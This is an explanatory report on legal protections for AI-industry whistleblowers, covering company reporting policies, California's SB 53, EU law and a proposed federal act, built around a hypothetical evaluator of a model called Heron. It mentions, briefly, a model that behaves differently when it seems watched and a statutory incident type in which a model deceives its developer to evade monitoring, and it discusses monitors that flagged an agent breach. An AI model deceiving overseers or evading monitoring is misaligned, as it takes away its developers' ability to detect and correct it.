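Two of the three researchers dismissed in October had investigated Hugging Face, but the suspicious timing isn't necessarily evidence of retaliation. People who investigate incidents handle unusually sensitive material and talk to outsiders more than other staff do, so they have more chances to break a rule about confidential information. A company that enforced such a rule fairly would still dismiss a disproportionate number of safety researchers. For the same reason, a strict rule on outside contact could silence safety researchers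 more than other staff, even if nobody intended it to.

### Why companies guard information

AI companies have good reasons to investigate leaks. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Knowledge of how to train a model is also valuable, and an employee can reveal an important design idea in a short message. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. A few weeks before OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, one of its engineers was under arrest for allegedly bugging a room where executives met, according to Free Press Journal. A security team that had just dealt with that case would naturally be suspicious of self-deleting messages.

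Secrecy can also help safety. If The Information's article described a real technique for making models more capable but harder to monitor, it may have encouraged rivals to copy that technique. Korbak and colleagues say the article undermined their work on limiting such designs across the industry, and give this as one argument that they had no reason to leak.

Companies can protect secrets while giving staff clear rules. OpenAI could keep Astra's design confidential and still publish a policy on which kinds of material employees may discuss with an evaluator and who has to approve exceptions. It could also tell dismissed employees in writing which rule they broke, an explanation Korbak says he did not receive.

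### How afraid are AI employees?

There is very little survey evidence on how dismissals and investigations affect willingness to report. The law student Gantt, writing for the labour law blog OnLabor, mentions an anonymous 2024 survey in which many employees of leading AI companies, including DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, expressed worry about their employers' approach to AI development. Gantt does not say who ran the survey, how many people answered or what share of them were worried. Worry about AI development is also different from fear of reporting it, since an employee can be alarmed by her company's plans but confident that nobody will punish her for saying so.

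A better survey would still face selection bias. Employees who worry about safety are more likely to answer a questionnaire about it, which would make concern look more common than it is. The most frightened employees may avoid even an anonymous form, especially one that asks about their team and seniority, which would make fear look less common than it is. Researchers could reduce both problems by inviting a random sample of staff and reporting how many declined, but they would probably need the company's help to draw the sample.

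The open letters and petitions that employees sign give some indirect evidence of their willingness to report. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking for protection for people who raise concerns. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. More recently, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Korbak and colleagues. A company can dismiss one critic much more easily than 394, so employees may feel safe signing a petition but still be afraid to report a specific danger that only a few of them know about.

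Research on other industries gives some idea of what happens to people who report. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of the cases, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. Some of these employees concealed their identities. The researchers found it surprising that any employees spoke up, given that 82% of those whose names became public said their employer had dismissed them, driven them to quit or significantly changed their responsibilities.

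The 82% figure is better evidence of what happens when an employee publicly exposes serious wrongdoing that her company wanted to hide than of the chance that any employee who reports a problem will suffer for it. The Heron evaluator's position is close to the first case. The figure covers a couple of dozen people at most and relies on their own accounts. Employees who lose their jobs are more likely to sue or talk to the press, and so more likely to be named in the record. If a manager listened to a report and fixed the problem, there would be no fraud case for the researchers to study. Most of the cases also predate the stronger protections that Congress gave corporate whistleblowers in 2002.

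However, doubt that a report will lead to action may deter employees more than fear does. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, surveyed government staff in 2010 about what would affect their decision to report wrongdoing. They cared more about whether their agency would act on the report than about unpleasant consequences for themselves. Federal employees have unusually secure jobs and no equity to lose, so AI researchers may give more weight to personal risk. Still, an employee has little reason to accept even a small risk if she expects her managers to do nothing.

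### Internal reporting channels

An internal channel is meant to reduce both problems by promising to protect the person who reports and sending the report to someone who can act. OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* in October 2024, five months after the dispute over its exit agreements. It offers staff an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation against people who report in good faith, and confirms that they may go to government agencies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of the same month promised an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy, protection from retaliation, and a way to take complaints about the officer in charge of the policy to the board. Google's public code of conduct also forbids retaliation, but it is a general document that does not specifically address dangerous models.

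The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven developers in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. Only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and the institute noted that the company did so only after press reports about its non-disparagement terms. Publishing a policy lets outsiders check who receives a report, what happens if it concerns a top executive, and whether contractors are covered. SB 53 has since required large developers to give certain safety staff an anonymous internal reporting channel.

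A policy that looks good on paper may still work badly in practice. To judge one, an outsider would want to know how many reports the company received, how long it took to answer them, how often it changed course as a result, and whether the people who reported still worked there a year later.

The best-documented example of an unheeded warning comes from OpenAI, which already had a published policy. In their October letter, Casar and the other lawmakers cited The New York Times in writing that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers added that OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it answered Casar's earlier questions on 31 August.

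Several people relayed this account, and the executives may remember the conversation differently. Companies also receive many warnings that turn out to be wrong, and people remember the ones that preceded a disaster. But OpenAI has since provided some evidence that better monitoring would have helped. Constantin reports that on 29 October, OpenAI said its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the incident through them. Engineers who build monitors after an incident know what the monitors need to catch, so these might not have done as well in July. Even so, a few hours' notice might have been enough for someone to stop the agents.

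Nobody has reported that OpenAI punished the two employees. They could speak up but couldn't make the executives act, and a ban on retaliation would not have changed that. An employee in their position may then consider going to the authorities, but she has already told the company she is worried. If the Heron evaluator has already warned her managers, they will know whom to suspect if the Attorney General later asks the company about the test. Even an anonymous hotline would not conceal her identity very well if only four people had seen the result.

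## Which reports by AI employees does the law protect now?

If the company works out that the Heron evaluator went to the Attorney General, the law may still forbid it to punish her, depending on her job, what she reported and whom she told. Most American whistleblower law protects reports of illegal acts, but it is doubtful that using a dangerous model inside a company is illegal.

### The Right to Warn letter

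*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published on 4 June 2024, complained that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried its signatories were not yet regulated. Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and was the only current employee of an AI company to sign by name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

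The signatories addressed the companies rather than legislators, and asked each company to commit to four principles:

1. It will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or similar benefits.
2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
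3. It will allow staff to raise concerns with those bodies or with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding for a company. The signatories accepted that staff should first raise concerns through an anonymous channel once an adequate one existed, but wanted them to remain free to go to the public until then.

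### Reports of broken laws

Most people who work on frontier models are in California, according to the Institute for Law & AI's guide *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. The most important existing law for them is section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which protects employees in every industry who report a violation of federal, state or local law to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a violation, so she is protected even if she turns out to be wrong. Her employer also may not punish her because it suspects she has reported something or might do so.

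The section does not cover contractors. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that AI companies often use contractors to run safety evaluations and to attack models to find weaknesses. A contractor who works full time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is an employee. An evaluator employed by an outside organisation such as METR would have a harder time doing so.

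The section also requires a suspected violation of law, and a lawsuit against xAI shows how an employee may try to meet that requirement. Devin Kim, an early engineer at the company, sued it in a California court in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). He says he pressed for safety mechanisms on the chatbot Grok, but his supervisor rejected them and fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to give company leaders a presentation on AI safety. In his complaint, he connects these safety concerns to lawbreaking by arguing that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. xAI did not immediately comment, and no court has tested Kim's account yet. SB 53 probably can't help him, because it took effect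 more than three months after he lost his job.

Kim is also suing for wrongful discharge, a claim that developed through court decisions. The whistleblower attorney Stephen Kohn thinks such claims make the gap smaller than the letter's signatories feared. He says public-policy exceptions in about 45 states, including California, let AI employees take concerns to the authorities even if nobody has broken a law, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections*. A judge might well agree that a company offends public policy by firing someone who warned the state about a possible blackout. But LawAI notes that even with a lawyer's help, it is often hard to predict whether a court will see a case that way. California's courts also look for the policy in a constitution, statute or regulation, so the evaluator's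 claim would still depend on written law, and she would learn whether it succeeded only after losing her job.

### Securities law after the listings of 2026

No federal whistleblower statute specifically covers AI. Securities law comes closest, but until this year it suited most frontier developers badly because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all private. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 may protect employees of publicly traded companies who report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of an SEC rule. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers private companies, but since a 2018 Supreme Court decision it has protected only people who report to the SEC. SEC Rule 21F-17, the basis of the 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements, also covers only reports of securities violations.

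Two of the three companies now have public shareholders. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic began trading on 19 November, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it had raised a record $81.3 billion. US staff at both companies can now use a law that has long covered Google's US staff.

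A listed company makes many more formal statements to investors than a private one, and an employee may know that one of them is false. If Heron's developer were listed and had told shareholders that its models passed every safety test, the evaluator could report a suspected fraud. She would have a much weaker case if it had said nothing about such tests, because companies don't have to tell investors everything, and she would need to explain why silence about this test misled them.

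### Trade secrets

The company could also sue her for wrongfully disclosing a trade secret, which can even lead to criminal charges. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. Heron's test results may well qualify.

Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". An employee can therefore show her evidence to a lawyer before deciding what to do. Kodama and Chen recommend consulting a lawyer before making any report, even an internal one, and note that many whistleblower lawyers offer free consultations.

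The federal immunity doesn't stop an employer from firing anyone, and its wording doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law. SB 53 lets some staff report such dangers to California's Attorney General, but a state law cannot widen a federal immunity. If the company sued the evaluator over a protected report, she could argue that the lawsuit was retaliation, but an immunity that clearly applied to her would protect her better.

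### How SB 53 turns safety promises into law

SB 53 widened protection for all California employees of frontier developers, including those who don't work on safety. It requires large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and it prohibits all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Breaking either rule violates state law, so section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation to the authorities or a superior.

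Before 2026, a company that ignored its own published safety policy was probably not breaking any law. The law now protects an engineer who reports it. LawAI considers this increase in reportable issues the law's major success. However, a company has a defence if it made a false statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. A vaguely worded policy would also be difficult to violate.

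### Who can report a lawful danger

SB 53 also added a chapter to the Labor Code that protects reports of catastrophic dangers even when the company has broken no law. This protection applies only to "covered employees", which California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

For this purpose, a critical safety incident can be any of four things:

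- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that causes death, injury or loss of property;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

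The Heron evaluator almost certainly qualifies, because assessing such risks is her job. It is much less clear who else does. LawAI observes that anyone who works on information security helps prevent theft of the weights, so a broad reading could cover a substantial share of a company's staff. A narrow reading might cover only the safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. A court may eventually have to decide. Until then, a security engineer who is considering a report has to guess whether the law protects her.

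It can also be unclear whether an employer is a frontier developer. On 26 January 2026, LawAI wrote that only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have crossed the law's computing-power threshold. Three days later, Kodama and Chen also listed Google and Anthropic among the companies that Californian and European rules govern.

### What a covered employee must believe

The law protects a covered employee's report if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53's rules on transparency and reporting.

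She has to connect her concern to the statute's definition of catastrophic risk, which sets a threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage in one incident, but she doesn't have to prove that a disaster will happen. LawAI worries that this requirement will deter people from reporting, since the harm from a new technology is very hard to calculate. A danger likely to kill 49 people falls below the threshold, and one that might kill hundreds in separate accidents may also fall outside the definition. A model that gives terrorists expert help with conventional explosives is excluded too, because explosives are not among the four kinds of weapon in the definition. LawAI used this example when criticising an earlier draft.

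Heron's evaluator is lucky to have a test on a replica network and an estimate of the damage. A colleague might have noticed only that Heron behaves differently when it seems to know someone is watching. This could be an early sign of something worse, but she would struggle to explain how it leads to a billion dollars of damage.

### Where the report can go

Covered employees may report to the state's Attorney General, including through an existing whistleblower hotline, to a "federal authority", to a superior, or to another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The statute doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI doubts that it includes members of Congress. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' own incident reports, is not on the list. Section 1102.5 still protects employees who report a violation of the law to that office, but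 probably not those who report a danger that breaks no law.

SB 53 exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law. The Attorney General may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies after considering trade secrets and security. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual anonymized summary of the reports, which should give the first official figures on how often employees use the law.

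The evaluator's report might achieve nothing even if the evaluator is safe from punishment. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has not broken a law, and may lack the expertise to judge a technical report.

Large frontier developers must also give covered staff a way to report anonymously inside the company. They must send the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. They must also share the reports and responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, but need not share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it. These rules address the problem of managers ignoring warnings, since an executive who did so would have to expect the board to hear about it.

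SB 53 lets an employee use the anonymous reporting channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but it bans retaliation against her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. An employee with an honest hunch could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 when the company punishes her. The law also does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify the person who made a report.

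### Contracts and remedies

A frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract or policy that stops covered employees from making these reports. It must also tell them about their rights, either with a notice in the workplace or in writing every year. A confidentiality agreement can still forbid employees to talk to a journalist or an outside evaluator. The statute doesn't define retaliation or specify whether it includes interference with an employee's equity, so an employee whose company blocked her from selling vested shares would have to persuade a court that this was retaliation.

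The remedies are stronger. Proving a motive is difficult when the evidence is in the employer's files, and SB 53 shifts much of that burden to the company. Suppose Heron's developer fires the evaluator six weeks after her report and says she mishandled data. She must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her firing. The company must then prove that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. It must do so by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, so it should lose if both explanations are plausible.

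She can also ask the court for a temporary order while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. A quick order could especially help someone whose visa gives her 60 days to find a new sponsor. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her lawyers.

California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, while other violations of SB 53 can cost a large developer up to $1 million each. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. Only the prospect of paying damages in a lawsuit might deter such a company, though the employee has to bring that lawsuit herself.

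### The amendments of September 2025

Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have protected many more people than the law does now. In July 2025, the bill covered employees and contractors of large developers (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). According to the San Francisco Public Press, early drafts also included board members and corporate officers. Between 2 and 5 September, legislators rewrote dozens of lines and limited the protections to safety staff.

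It is not publicly known who asked for the new definition. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, told the Public Press that he could not remember the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. Letters in the legislature's files show that industry opponents had objected strongly to the earlier whistleblower provisions. A later analysis by the Assembly committee acknowledges that legislators narrowed the bill in several ways to address opponents' concerns.

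Some early supporters were disappointed. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, found the narrower scope "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know that a risk was large enough. An expert panel convened by the governor had recommended covering all employees, contractors and third parties. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also criticizes the law but credits it with giving employees a secure channel and requiring companies to post notices of their rights.

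SB 53 lets covered employees report a danger that has not yet harmed anyone, so the Public Press goes too far when it concludes that the law mostly protects people only after someone has been hurt. Three of the four critical safety incidents do involve harm that has already happened, but the law uses that list to define which employees it covers. The Public Press's comparison with federal laws for aviation, railways and cars is better supported. Those laws protect employees and contractors who report safety hazards, and they don't require a minimum number of deaths.

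Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower text. He said that if the law protected too many people, more of them might use it unfairly against their employers, and that companies had a real interest in protecting their trade secrets. LawAI adds that safety staff are likely to be best placed to assess these risks, so their reports should be better informed.

The argument about trade secrets is weaker than it first appears, because SB 53 protects reports to officials and to people inside the company, and keeps those reports out of public records. An engineer who tells the Attorney General about Heron reveals no more to competitors than the evaluator would. The argument about quality is better, because a small state office could waste much of its time on misunderstandings by people who have never seen a safety test. But safety staff don't see everything, and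 an engineer may be the only person who knows that someone switched off Heron's monitoring to finish a project on time.

### Wider protection in other places

That engineer would be better protected in New York or Illinois. New York protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", and its law also covers contractors. Illinois uses similar wording and requires only a good-faith belief. Neither state limits this protection to safety staff or sets a minimum number of deaths. Ziosi and colleagues note that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks for frontier AI in both states, but New York kept its existing whistleblower law instead of copying California's definition. In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who reasonably believe it is in the public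 interest to report a likely danger to someone's health or safety.

The European Union mainly protects reports of broken rules, but it has rules that make dangerous conduct illegal. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable models, so an employee who reports that a company has ignored such a risk may be reporting a violation. Article 87 of the Act extends the EU Whistleblower Directive to these reports. Kodama and Chen wrote in January 2026 that enforceable protection would start in August 2026 for employees whose contracts fall under EU law. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed delaying other parts of the Act, mainly its rules on high-risk systems.

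The directive covers employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, as well as relatives who might face retaliation over a report. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not protect relatives, even though couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI. But the directive is little help to most staff at frontier AI companies, because their contracts fall under Californian law. The AI Act also might not cover Heron at all, since its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market.

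Companies that signed the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI but not Meta, have separately promised not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they learned through work for the company. The promise applies whether or not a law was broken, and whatever the person's job title. An employee in California could cite it, but it was made to a European regulator, and she might not be able to enforce it in court.

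### Five disclosures compared

The table applies these laws to people who work for a large frontier developer in California. The "lawful danger" is the company's use of Heron, assuming this use breaks no law and is serious enough to count as a catastrophic risk.

| Disclosure | Protected? | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Any employee reports a broken law to the state Attorney General | Yes | Labor Code section 1102.5 |
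| A safety researcher reports a lawful danger to the Attorney General | Yes | SB 53 |
| An engineer outside safety work reports the same danger to the Attorney General | Probably not | No statute; possibly a wrongful-discharge claim |
| An employee gives confidential test results to an outside safety group | No | None |
| An employee posts the results on social media | No | None |

If the engineer can find a sentence in the company's published framework that its use of Heron contradicts, she is reporting a violation of the law, and section 1102.5 protects her. She could also tell the safety researcher, who could report the danger with full protection, but SB 53 probably wouldn't protect the engineer for passing the information on.

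The First Amendment restrains the government, so it does not stop a private company from firing someone over a social media post. Federal labour law protects some public statements about pay and working conditions, but these would seldom include a model's test results. An employee who speaks publicly without revealing anything confidential, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic, has much less to fear from trade-secret law but could still be fired for speaking.

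### Outside safety groups and the press

The lack of legal protection for reports to outside groups drew attention in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at LawAI, wrote that California law protects disclosures to the government, to law enforcement or within the company. He knew of no law that protected disclosures to private third parties or the press, and thought there "probably shouldn't be" one, according to Nolan. He added that the law did not settle whether OpenAI was right to fire the researchers, since he did not know what they had shared.

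Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold have argued elsewhere that an overly broad law could let a disgruntled employee give technical secrets to a competitor with impunity. LawAI warns that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help someone else reproduce it. A government office, by contrast, can keep a report confidential. It would also be difficult to write a law that protects disclosures to METR but not to an organisation that a rival company has just set up.

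However, outside evaluators often know more about testing models than the officials to whom employees can legally report. The Heron evaluator can safely send her results to an Attorney General's office, which may not understand them, while METR could probably assess them in days. A law that let officials share reports with approved experts could reduce this problem. It would be harder to help employees whose reports officials understood but ignored, and the fourth demand in Right to Warn was meant for them.

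EU law gives that employee some protection. Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* treats any disclosure to an outsider, whether a journalist or a safety group, as public. The EU directive counts a disclosure as public only if it makes the information available to the public, so privately sending a file to METR would probably not count. But the directive protects people who go public after the authorities have failed to take appropriate action, normally within three months, or who have reasonable grounds to believe the public is in imminent danger. If the directive covered the Heron evaluator, she could report to the authorities in January and go to a newspaper in April if they had done nothing.

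## How could the law protect AI whistleblowers better?

In California, an engineer outside the safety team who sees someone switch off Heron's monitoring and reports it has little protection unless she can name a law the company has broken. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would protect her in every state and would be the first federal whistleblower law written for AI.

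### Who and what the bill covers

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors of any business that pays them for their work. It sets no threshold for computing power or revenue and applies regardless of an employee's job title.

She can report an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a system at or beyond the current state of the art. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about foreign spies, which he says led OpenAI to fire him, described such a weakness. She can also report an "AI violation", which is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

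The phrase "substantial and specific danger" matters most, because it covers conduct that breaks no law. It also sets no minimum number of deaths, so it could cover a model that helps terrorists with ordinary explosives, a case SB 53 leaves out. The phrase comes from the law that protects federal employees, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have applied it for decades without requiring a catastrophe. The employee needs only a reasonable belief, as under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code.

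She may report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, she may tell a supervisor or a colleague with authority to act. The bill also protects people who testify or assist in an official investigation. If the bill had been law, an OpenAI employee could have answered Representative Casar's October questions herself, as long as her answers concerned a danger or violation the bill covers.

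Secrets could leak when employees report to Congress. Congressional offices are poor places to store an attack method or a model's design, and foreign spies already have reasons to target them. LawAI recommends a designated government office or hotline that can handle sensitive material, and suggests that lawmakers worried about trade secrets could protect only the reports made there. The bill doesn't create one. Protecting only that channel would be more secure, but an employee would have no other protected way to report if its officials ignored her or couldn't understand her evidence. Congress could set up the office and keep the other channels for reports that omit technical details.

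The bill also doesn't close the gap in the federal trade-secret immunity. The bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting. If the evaluator gave an agency Heron's confidential test results to show a danger that broke no law, the company could argue that her disclosure was unlawful and so not protected by the bill. She might win that argument, but Congress could settle it by extending the immunity to every report the bill covers.

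### How a retaliation claim would work

An employee who believes her company punished her for reporting would first complain to the US Department of Labor. The bill takes its burden of proof from a law for airline workers, and SB 53 uses the same test. Once the employee shows that her report was a contributing factor in the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway.

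If the department hasn't decided within 180 days, and she didn't cause the delay in bad faith, she can sue in federal court and ask for a jury. An employee who wins gets her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. If the evaluator lost nine months of her $350,000 salary, double back pay would come to $525,000.

The time limits are less clear. An employee may not sue more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after she learned the relevant facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a July analysis for the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) take the later of the first two dates as the deadline. The bill doesn't contain the words "whichever is later", so a company could argue for the earlier one. The ten-year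 limit supports the analysts' reading, since it would serve no purpose if every claim expired within six years.

The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* welcomes the bill's long time limits for lawsuits because they give people time to find a new job before suing. But workers must first file a complaint with the Labor Department, and for that step the bill adopts the airline law's procedures, which give them 90 days. An engineer who thought she had three years could miss that deadline and lose her claim. Congress could remove this risk by writing a longer period for the complaint into the bill.

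A company could not use a non-disclosure agreement or any other contract to take these rights away, or force an employee into private arbitration before she sought help from the department or a court.

### The bill's progress in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. BillTrack50 lists seven Senate sponsors, three Republicans and four Democrats. Supporters range from the National Employment Law Project to the National Decency Coalition, according to Grassley's office. Despite this support, PolicySoup's tracking page still showed the bill in the Senate's labour committee in July 2026, with no recorded activity.

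In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons tried a faster route by proposing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that Congress had almost no chance left to act on AI before the midterm elections. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In early December, the whistleblower protections were still not law, and it was unclear whether the final defence bill would include them. If the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to start again.

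Another proposal, the Great American AI Act, would protect whistleblowers as part of a much larger law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it overrides so many state AI laws. Overriding those laws could also hurt whistleblowers. If Congress cancelled SB 53's duty to follow published safety frameworks, a Californian engineer could no longer report a breach of it as a violation of state law.

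### Dangers the company says it has handled

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want to remove the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that with those words, a whistleblower would have to establish both that a danger existed and that the company responded inadequately, which no comparable federal law requires. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so a company could point to almost any measure it had taken.

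Heron's managers could cite their filter as a response to the danger. If the evaluator has managed to bypass it, she has good grounds to call that response inadequate. A contractor who saw only the original test would have a much weaker case, because he knows about the danger but not what the company did next. Someone who has just found a danger might have to wait before reporting it to the authorities, since the company would have had no time to respond.

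The analysts slightly overstate the burden, because the bill requires only a reasonable belief that the company has failed to respond. They also don't discuss a possible advantage of the wording, which gives staff a reason to ask what the company is doing before they go to the government. That could spare officials from investigating dangers that engineers are already fixing. Still, employees have to decide whether to report before any court has explained the phrase. Congress could remove it and let investigators consider the company's response after receiving a report.

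### Violations of state law

The bill covers breaches of federal law but not state law, although most American rules on frontier AI come from the states. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover state AI laws too, and to list state regulators and attorneys general among the permitted channels for reports. A Californian who reports that her company has ignored its safety framework has protection under state law, but she couldn't claim the federal bill's double back pay unless her report also described a serious danger. A colleague who made the same report from the company's Texas office might have no protection.

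The amendment would require federal officials to interpret state AI laws that no court has yet explained. The analysts accept that this would complicate cases. The reasonable-belief test would help, because officials could ask whether the employee had good grounds to suspect a violation without deciding exactly what the state law required.

They would also protect employees who lawfully help someone else make a report. SB 53 probably wouldn't protect the engineer who tells Heron's safety researcher about the disabled monitoring, but this change would. Another amendment would protect an employee who refuses an order she reasonably believes would break federal law or a state AI law.

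### Evaluators who work for someone else

An evaluator at an organisation such as METR may see results that most of the developer's staff don't. She might notice that the developer had published only the favourable results or misled a regulator about the rest. But she works for METR, and if the developer pays neither her nor METR, the bill would not prohibit it from punishing her by cutting off her access to the model.

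Congress has faced this problem before with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protected staff at listed companies. The Labor Department read the law narrowly and, according to Gitau and colleagues, dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many of them because the person worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that it also covered employees of a listed company's contractors.

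The analysts would protect anyone whose written agreement with the developer gives them access to a non-public AI system or related safety information. LawAI also wants to protect outside testers, including volunteers. Requiring a written agreement would still leave out independent researchers who find dangers in public models without the company's permission. Sayidali and colleagues note that a company can suspend these researchers' accounts or sue them.

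Even with legal protection, an evaluator would need a remedy other than double back pay, which doesn't help someone who has kept her salary but lost access to the model. A court would have to be able to restore her access. A developer could still decline to renew its agreement with her and say it had found a better evaluator.

### Equity, visas and the timing of a dismissal

The bill does not mention equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures in which the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. They think an employee could probably recover vested shares under the bill, but courts disagree about unvested ones and often call their value speculative. In *Shah v. Skillz*, a California court held that stock options were not wages.

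Their amendment would count equity as part of back pay. Suppose the Heron evaluator's $1.5 million in unvested equity would have vested evenly over the next three years. In nine months without work, she would lose $375,000 of it as well as $262,500 in salary. If the court doubled both, she would receive $1,275,000, compared with $525,000 if it doubled only her salary. The objection that nobody knows what the shares are worth is weaker since Anthropic listed, because a court can look up the price, but it remains strong for private companies. Sayidali and colleagues also want to add a sentence that expressly lists cancelling equity as a form of retaliation.

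Money paid years later won't help someone who has had to leave the country. Gitau and colleagues would count it as retaliation if a company withdrew or failed to renew a worker's visa petition because she had made a report. A worker who made a credible case could stay and work for up to two years, and could renew that period while her complaint was pending. An employee whose visa was about to expire might invent a complaint to get this protection, so officials would need documents showing both the report and what the company did afterwards. The proposal would also make the bill part of the dispute over immigration, and the bill could lose Republican votes as a result.

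Another amendment would presume retaliation if a company punished someone within 90 days of her report, unless the company proved otherwise. California adopted this rule for several of its employment laws in a 2023 statute, SB 497. An evaluator fired six weeks after her report would no longer need an email or a witness to connect the firing to the report.

Employers could object that someone who expects to lose her job might file a report to protect herself. The presumption would make dismissing her harder but not impossible, since the company could rebut it with written warnings from before the report. A manager could also wait until day 91 to dismiss her, and she would then have to rely on the contributing-factor test, which has no such cut-off.

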